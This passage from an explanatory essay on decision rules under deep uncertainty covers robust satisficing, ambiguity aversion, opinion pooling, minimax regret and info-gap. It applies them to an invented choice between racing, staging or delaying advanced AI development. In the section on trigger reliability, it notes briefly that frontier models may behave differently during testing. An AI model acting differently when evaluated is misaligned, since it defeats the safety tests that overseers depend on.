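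They are unsure how persuasive this defence is. Researchers in the field often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists. It also fails when analysts count futures, as they usually do in RDM, because exactly one future will happen.

### Why settle for good enough?

The second challenge is to explain why planners should count the cases in which a strategy is good enough rather than those in which it is best. Martin Starr's domain criterion, proposed in the 1960s, counts the probability distributions under which each option has the highest expected utility. It is also a way to choose robust options, but it does not involve satisficing.

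Herbert Simon introduced satisficing for people who look at options one at a time and need to know when to stop searching. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this reason does not justify the rule when planners can compare all their options side by side. Planners also should not pick a worse option when they could have a better one without giving anything up. They could avoid this by using robust satisficing only to narrow the list, then choosing among the remaining options on other grounds.

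A better justification may come from voting theory, if we treat each plausible probability distribution as a voter. Starr's rule is like an election in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter votes for every candidate they find acceptable.

Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins under plurality voting. If someone divides it into versions with large and small subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone would then win with 40%. With approval voting, most people who accept one combined policy would accept the other, so dividing the policy would do much less harm. This matters for planners because they can divide almost any policy into many slightly different versions.

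The argument works only if "good enough" means a fixed standard. RDM researchers often define it by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best available result, so whether an option passes can depend on the alternatives. Suppose an option yields 60, the best alternative yields 75, and planners accept a regret of up to 20. The option passes with a regret of 15. If someone adds an alternative that yields 90, the first option's regret rises to 30 and it fails, although it still yields 60.

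Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. If runaway warming were going to make the planet uninhabitable whatever people did, every policy would have zero regret, but the result would still be catastrophic. Lempert and his colleagues defended regret because leaders want to avoid choices that look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters much less than keeping irrelevant options from changing the result.

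They reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing. Approval voting may be better than naming one favourite, but other voting systems that need no standard of acceptability could be better still. Past results can't settle the question either, because planners haven't used these methods for long enough to observe their long-run effects.

A single standard ignores how badly a strategy fails, which is a more serious problem for decisions that could end in catastrophe. If one strategy falls slightly short of the standard in 20% of futures and another ends in disaster in 19%, counting failures favours the second. Planners can add a separate limit on disasters, but they must then decide how much ordinary performance to give up to meet it.

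### Rules that use several probabilities

Economists have developed formal rules that lie between using a single probability and using none. These rules allow for ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn can explain this preference, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely.

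Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed one such rule in 1989, maximin over a set of probability distributions. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, finds the lowest result for each option, and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest:

choose the option a that maximises the minimum, over all p in P, of the expected utility of a under p.

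If the town's set P runs from 10% to 50% and utility is measured in pounds, the lowest expected values are £25 million for heavy discharge, £55 million for moderate and £45 million for light. The town should choose moderate discharge. Under ordinary maximin, which doesn't use probabilities, it would choose light.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule gives the most pessimistic distribution too much influence. The rule can rank two policies equally even if one does much better under moderate assumptions. Adding a single expert's opinion can also change the result. If one more expert put the chance that the lake is fragile at 90%, the lowest expected value of moderate discharge would be £43 million, and the town would have to switch to light discharge.

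In the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, the decision-maker also gives each distribution a weight. The value of an option is

the sum, over all distributions, of weight × φ(expected utility under that distribution),

where φ is a function that curves downwards for someone who dislikes ambiguity. The curve makes low expected utilities count for more, in the same way that a curved utility function makes bad outcomes count for more. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

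Suppose the town gives a weight of 75% to the expert who says 10% and 25% to the one who says 50%. The weighted average is 20%, the town's best guess. At that probability, heavy discharge has an expected value of £70 million and moderate discharge £64 million. If φ is a logarithm, the ranking reverses, because heavy discharge is as good as an unambiguous £62.6 million and moderate discharge is as good as an unambiguous £63.8 million. This model lets the town give an extreme expert a small weight, but people who disagree about which expert to believe will also disagree about the weights.

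Ambiguity aversion does not always favour the policy that looks more cautious. TranSpread's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a climate model in which aversion to ambiguity about warming and its damage leads to larger emission cuts, but aversion to ambiguity about the cost of the cuts leads to smaller ones.

### Paying to avoid information

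The standard objection to these rules is that people who follow them may pay to avoid information, or make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. Suppose someone can bet on a fair coin that has already landed out of sight. The bet pays £100 for heads and nothing for tails, and the alternative is a guaranteed £40. The probability of heads is known, so under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the bet is worth £50 and the person takes it.

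A bag contains one ball, which is either red or black, and the chance that it is red is between 10% and 90%. A helper who has seen both the coin and the ball offers to say whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the coin shows heads only if the ball is red, so the chance of heads is anywhere from 10% to 90%. If they do not match, the coin shows heads only if the ball is black, and the range is the same. Either answer lowers the worst-case value of the bet to £10, so the person would switch to the £40. Someone who foresees this would pay up to £10 not to hear the answer. A person who maximises expected utility with one probability distribution would never pay to avoid free information.

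One reply is that people should choose a whole plan in advance and keep to it. A plan to bet no matter what the helper says is worth £50, so hearing the answer does no harm. Keeping to a plan is easier for a government that can commit itself than for one that reconsiders after each piece of news.

Another reply is to choose a set of probabilities that prevents the conflict. Here, the set would have to allow the chance of heads to be as low as 10% after either answer. The person would then refuse the bet from the start, which is consistent but means treating a fair coin as if it might be heavily biased.

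The problem also seems less likely when information bears directly on the choice. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, found that robust criteria supported more early emission cuts than expected utility did, and that information was worth more under them. The objection shows that a general rule can go wrong, but a planner may still have good reason to find out where a climate threshold lies.

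### Framing the decision

All these rules start from a table of options, possible states of the world and results. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) argues that decision theorists pay too little attention to how people construct that table, and that the main contribution of methods such as RDM and adaptive planning is to help people construct it.

He gives the example of a study of Boston's water supply by Brown and colleagues. Planners wanted the reservoirs to have at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any year. The researchers first worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the present system miss that target. This divided the possible climates into two groups, one too dry and one wet enough. Scientists then had to judge only how likely the dry group was, which is easier than forecasting the climate in detail.

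But the simpler table leaves out information. It counts a climate as too dry whether it lowers reliability to 94% or to 30%. In a similar study of water planning in California, which Helgeson also describes, the researchers reduced 16 uncertain factors to three and found two sets of conditions in which the base plan tended to fail. The two sets covered only 75% of the failures, and in one set the plan succeeded in 39% of the simulations.

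Dividing possible futures by the conditions under which one plan fails can also bias the comparison, since another plan may fail under different ones. Analysts can repeat the exercise with each plan as the starting point. Helgeson notes that this conflicts with the usual view in decision theory, in which people settle on one description of the problem before they choose.

The studies that compared methods somewhat support his argument, because the largest differences seem to have come from how researchers generated the options. But analysts still need a rule for choosing, however they frame the decision. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that analysts need some idea of what makes a decision good before they can know what information to emphasise. The town on the lake benefits greatly from considering moderate discharge, but it must still decide whether the extra protection is worth £6 million.

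## One AI choice worked under each decision rule

A government's choice of AI strategy can take the same form as the town's choice about its lake, with a few options and two ways the world might turn out. In this invented example, the government can race, delay, or proceed by stages, and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) may prove easy or hard. A world without advanced AI has a value of zero.

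| Strategy | Payoff if alignment is easy | Payoff if it is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | −100 | 120 |
| Staged | 80 | −10 | 30 |
| Delay | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Racing brings the full benefits if alignment is easy and a catastrophe if it is hard. Delay gives up some of the benefits but leaves time to solve alignment if it is hard. A staged plan loses less time than Delay, but it relies on triggers to stop development before a catastrophe. If alignment is hard, the staged plan yields 20 when the triggers work and −100 when they fail. The triggers work with probability d = 0.75, so the expected payoff in that case is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10.

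If p is the probability that alignment is hard, the expected values are

Race: 100 − 200p; Staged: 80 − 90p; Delay: 60 − 40p.

Race is best when p is below 18%, Staged from 18% to 40%, and Delay above 40%. The government therefore needs to know which of these ranges p falls in, but not its exact value.

### Pooling three experts

Suppose the government consults three experts, who put p at 0.1%, 10% and 60%. It can average the probabilities, which gives 23%, or take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 5%. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the experts' odds are 0.001, 0.111 and 1.5. Their product is 0.000167, and the cube root of that is 0.055. Converting back to a probability gives 0.055 ÷ 1.055, or 0.052.

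| Source of the probability | p | Race | Staged | Delay | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.1% | 99.8 | 79.9 | 60.0 | Race |
| Second expert | 10% | 80.0 | 71.0 | 56.0 | Race |
| Third expert | 60% | −20.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 | Delay |
| Average of probabilities | 23.4% | 53.3 | 59.0 | 50.7 | Staged |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.2% | 89.6 | 75.3 | 57.9 | Race |

The average supports a staged plan, although none of the experts ranks it first. It is everyone's second choice.

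*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is exactly right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. That would be the case if one of the three experts had the right model of AI and the government could not tell who. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that a single unreliable expert can't move an average very far, but can move the geometric mean by any amount. If the first expert said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the average would stay at 23%, while the geometric mean would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

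Averaging also has a guarantee about accuracy. Elkin and Pettigrew explain in *Opinion Pooling* that when experts disagree, the squared error of their average is always smaller than the average of their squared errors. Here, those two errors are 0.59 and 0.66 if alignment turns out to be hard, and 0.05 and 0.12 if it is easy. So a government that would otherwise pick one expert at random can expect a smaller squared error if it uses the average. The geometric mean has no such guarantee. Its squared error would be only 0.003 if alignment were easy, but 0.90 if it were hard, which is larger than the experts' average of 0.66.

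The main argument for the geometric mean is that it gives weight to confident experts. An expert who says 0.1% rather than 5% may have a good reason, but the difference barely changes an arithmetic average. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the experts learn something before or after the government pools their opinions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, consider this property important when the experts share the same information and differ only in how they interpret it.

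Suppose an experiment produces a result that is three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. If the experts update first and the government then averages their new probabilities, p is 36% and Staged is best. If the government averages first and then updates, p is 48% and Delay is best. The geometric mean gives 14% in either order. If the order matters, someone could influence the decision by choosing when to release the result.

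Elkin and Pettigrew are less troubled by this. They argue that an expert who thought the evidence more likely in advance should get more weight once it arrives. In this example, the third expert's weight rises from a third to a half, and both orders then give 48%.

The geometric mean has a similar problem, because its result depends on how the government divides up the possibilities. Suppose the experts also disagree about whether the triggers would work if alignment were hard, and put the chance at 50%, 75% and 95%. If the government pools their views on three outcomes (easy, hard with working triggers, and hard with failed triggers), the combined probability that alignment is hard falls from 5.2% to 4.7%, even though no expert has become more optimistic about alignment.

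Neither method suits experts who have each studied separate evidence. Dietrich and List show that if such experts start from the same opinion, their odds should be multiplied. With a shared starting point of 50%, multiplying the three experts' odds would give a p of only 0.017%. But AI researchers have read much of the same work, so multiplying their odds would count the same evidence several times.

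Track records offer some support for the geometric mean. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied that the geometric mean consistently does better than the arithmetic mean on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. But those questions have since been answered, and the question of how hard it is to align superintelligence may not resemble them.

The average seems the better choice here. Field's survey suggests that experts disagree largely because they have different models of what AI is, which is close to the case where averaging is exactly right. This judgement is far from certain, since the experts may all be wrong, and it is the only reason the government chooses Staged over Race.

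Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss keeping the experts' full range of opinions instead of merging them. If the government applied Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule to the range from 0.1% to 60%, it would delay, because the lowest expected value is 36 for Delay, compared with 26 for Staged and −20 for Race. Only the third expert's number affects this result. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that an expert who knows how a group will use the range can distort it by giving an extreme answer.

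### Regret and the worst case

The government can use minimax regret or maximin without deciding whom to believe. Minimax regret leads it to choose Staged, whose largest regret, 30, is the lowest of any strategy. Maximin leads it to choose Delay, whose worst payoff, 20, is the highest.

But the −10 for Staged is an expected value, calculated with a 75% probability that the triggers work. The government can remove this probability by listing separately the case where the triggers work and the case where they fail.

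| Strategy | Regret if alignment is easy | If hard and triggers work | If hard and triggers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Staged | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Delay | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The largest regret for Staged is now 120, so Delay is the minimax-regret choice. Only the government's description of AI has changed. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that the chosen action can vary greatly with the list of possible states. They think the list should be realistic, with every credible state and none that the evidence rules out, but they admit that "realistic" is hard to define. The government's new description doesn't affect expected value here, because the probabilities of the two new cases add up to p.

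The minimax regret choice also depends on which options are available. If an international agreement made racing impossible, the best available payoff with easy alignment would fall from 100 to 80. Delay's largest regret would then be 20 and Staged's would still be 30, so minimax regret would switch from Staged to Delay because an option it had not selected was removed. This violates Chernoff's condition, which requires that an option worth choosing from a long list still be worth choosing from a shorter list that includes it. *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance* includes an exercise on this condition.

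A planner can sometimes reduce regret by dividing a population between options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends this for medical treatments when nobody knows which is better. If the government could put 80% of the world under the staged plan and 20% under Delay, and the payoffs averaged, the largest regret would fall to 24. The payoffs probably would not average, though, because a catastrophe that began under the staged plan could also kill the people under Delay.

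### The required result

Info-gap ranks options by how wrong an estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. To use it, the government needs a best estimate and a required result. Suppose it takes the second expert's 10% as its estimate of p and sets a minimum expected value. The table shows how far p could rise above 10% before each strategy fell below that minimum, with 0.05 meaning five percentage points.

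| Required expected value | Race | Staged | Delay | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Never meets it | Race |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.15 | Staged |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.65 | Delay |

Governments that use the same estimate can therefore choose different strategies, depending on how good an outcome they require. Race is the best choice if the requirement is above about 64, Staged if it is between 44 and 64, and Delay if it is lower. When the requirement is very low, other strategies can also tolerate any error, so Delay no longer has an advantage.

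Sniedovich's objection that info-gap depends on a poor estimate has less force here because only one number is uncertain, and a higher p makes all three strategies worse. If the estimate were 15% instead of 10%, every robustness score would fall by 0.05 and the ranking would stay the same. But choosing the requirement is then much like choosing a probability. Requiring 70, 50 or 30 leads to the same choice as maximising expected value with a p of 15%, 33% or 75% respectively. A government that cannot agree on p may find it just as hard to agree on the requirement.

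### How reliable the triggers must be

If alignment is hard, Staged's regret is 120 × (1 − d), which is below Delay's largest regret of 40 only if d is more than two-thirds. The range of p over which Staged has the highest expected value also depends on d. If the triggers worked 90% of the time, that range would be 16% to 63%. If they worked 50% of the time, Staged would not beat both of the other strategies at any p.

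A trigger works only if a test detects the danger, someone acts on the result, and the safeguard succeeds. If each step has an independent 91% chance of success, all three succeed about 75% of the time. Nobody has measured these chances for frontier AI, where models may behave differently during testing and companies can rewrite their own thresholds.

The required reliability also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The first row of this table repeats the original example, and in the next two rows the catastrophe is 10 and 100 times worse. d stays at 0.75 except in the last column.

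| Payoff of a catastrophe | Staged's payoff if alignment is hard | Race is best below | Delay is best above | d needed for Staged to beat Delay on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −10 | 18% | 40% | 67% |
| −1,000 | −235 | 2.5% | 7.3% | 96% |
| −10,000 | −2,485 | 0.27% | 0.79% | 99.6% |

At −1,000, the average of the three experts supports Delay and the geometric mean supports Staged, so the choice still depends on the pooling method. Staged would have the highest expected value at the average only if its triggers worked at least 94% of the time. It would beat Delay on regret only if they worked at least 96% of the time, so each of the three steps would have to succeed almost 99% of the time.

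The maximin choice is Delay in every row, so it does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. It does not depend on the benefits either, and would still be Delay if racing were worth a million with easy alignment.

### What the example leaves out

The payoffs are as open to dispute as the probabilities. Setting a catastrophe at −100 and a successful race at 100 treats the catastrophe as being as bad as the success is good, compared with a world without advanced AI. Someone who cares mainly about future generations might set the catastrophe at −10,000. An elderly patient who might die during a delay could give Delay a payoff of 30 instead of 60 for the case where alignment is easy. With the other payoffs at their original values, Delay would then beat Staged only if p were above 63%. These two people could accept the same forecasts and still want different strategies.

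The example also assumes that Delay always works. If waiting solved a hard alignment problem only 75% of the time, and a catastrophe followed otherwise, Delay would yield −10 when alignment was hard, the same as Staged. It would still yield less than Staged when alignment was easy, so there would be no reason to choose it. Gan observes that any rule for pacing AI fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A delay of fixed length leaves the remaining danger uncertain, while a delay that lasts until AI is safe could have any length. The example's single payoff of 20 for Delay doesn't reflect either uncertainty.

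Two states also cannot cover everything that might happen. For example, alignment could be easy but a small group could use AI to seize power, or alignment could be hard but the difficulty could become obvious early.

The example counts the benefits lost by halting but not the danger of falling behind rivals, which is probably its most important omission. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty to halt frontier development and the consequences of a wrong decision. A country that wrongly refuses to sign risks human extinction, while one that wrongly halts gives up the benefits of AI and may fall behind countries that do not sign or comply.

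Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will race whatever the government does, and that the rival's racing causes a catastrophe for everyone if alignment is hard. Delay's payoff with hard alignment falls from 20 to −40, and Staged's falls from −10 to −55. Race now has the highest expected payoff for any p below 31%, including the experts' average of 23%. Delay and Staged are worth less because they prevent fewer catastrophes, even before counting any military or economic disadvantage. Minimax regret still picks Staged, and maximin still picks Delay.

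But a government may be able to change what its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game model to show that a mutual pause on superintelligence is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be sure it would gain from racing. In the worked example, a treaty that cut the chance of a rival racing from 50% to 10% would make Staged the best strategy again at the experts' average. That would give the government a reason to negotiate before choosing its pace, an option the original table does not include.
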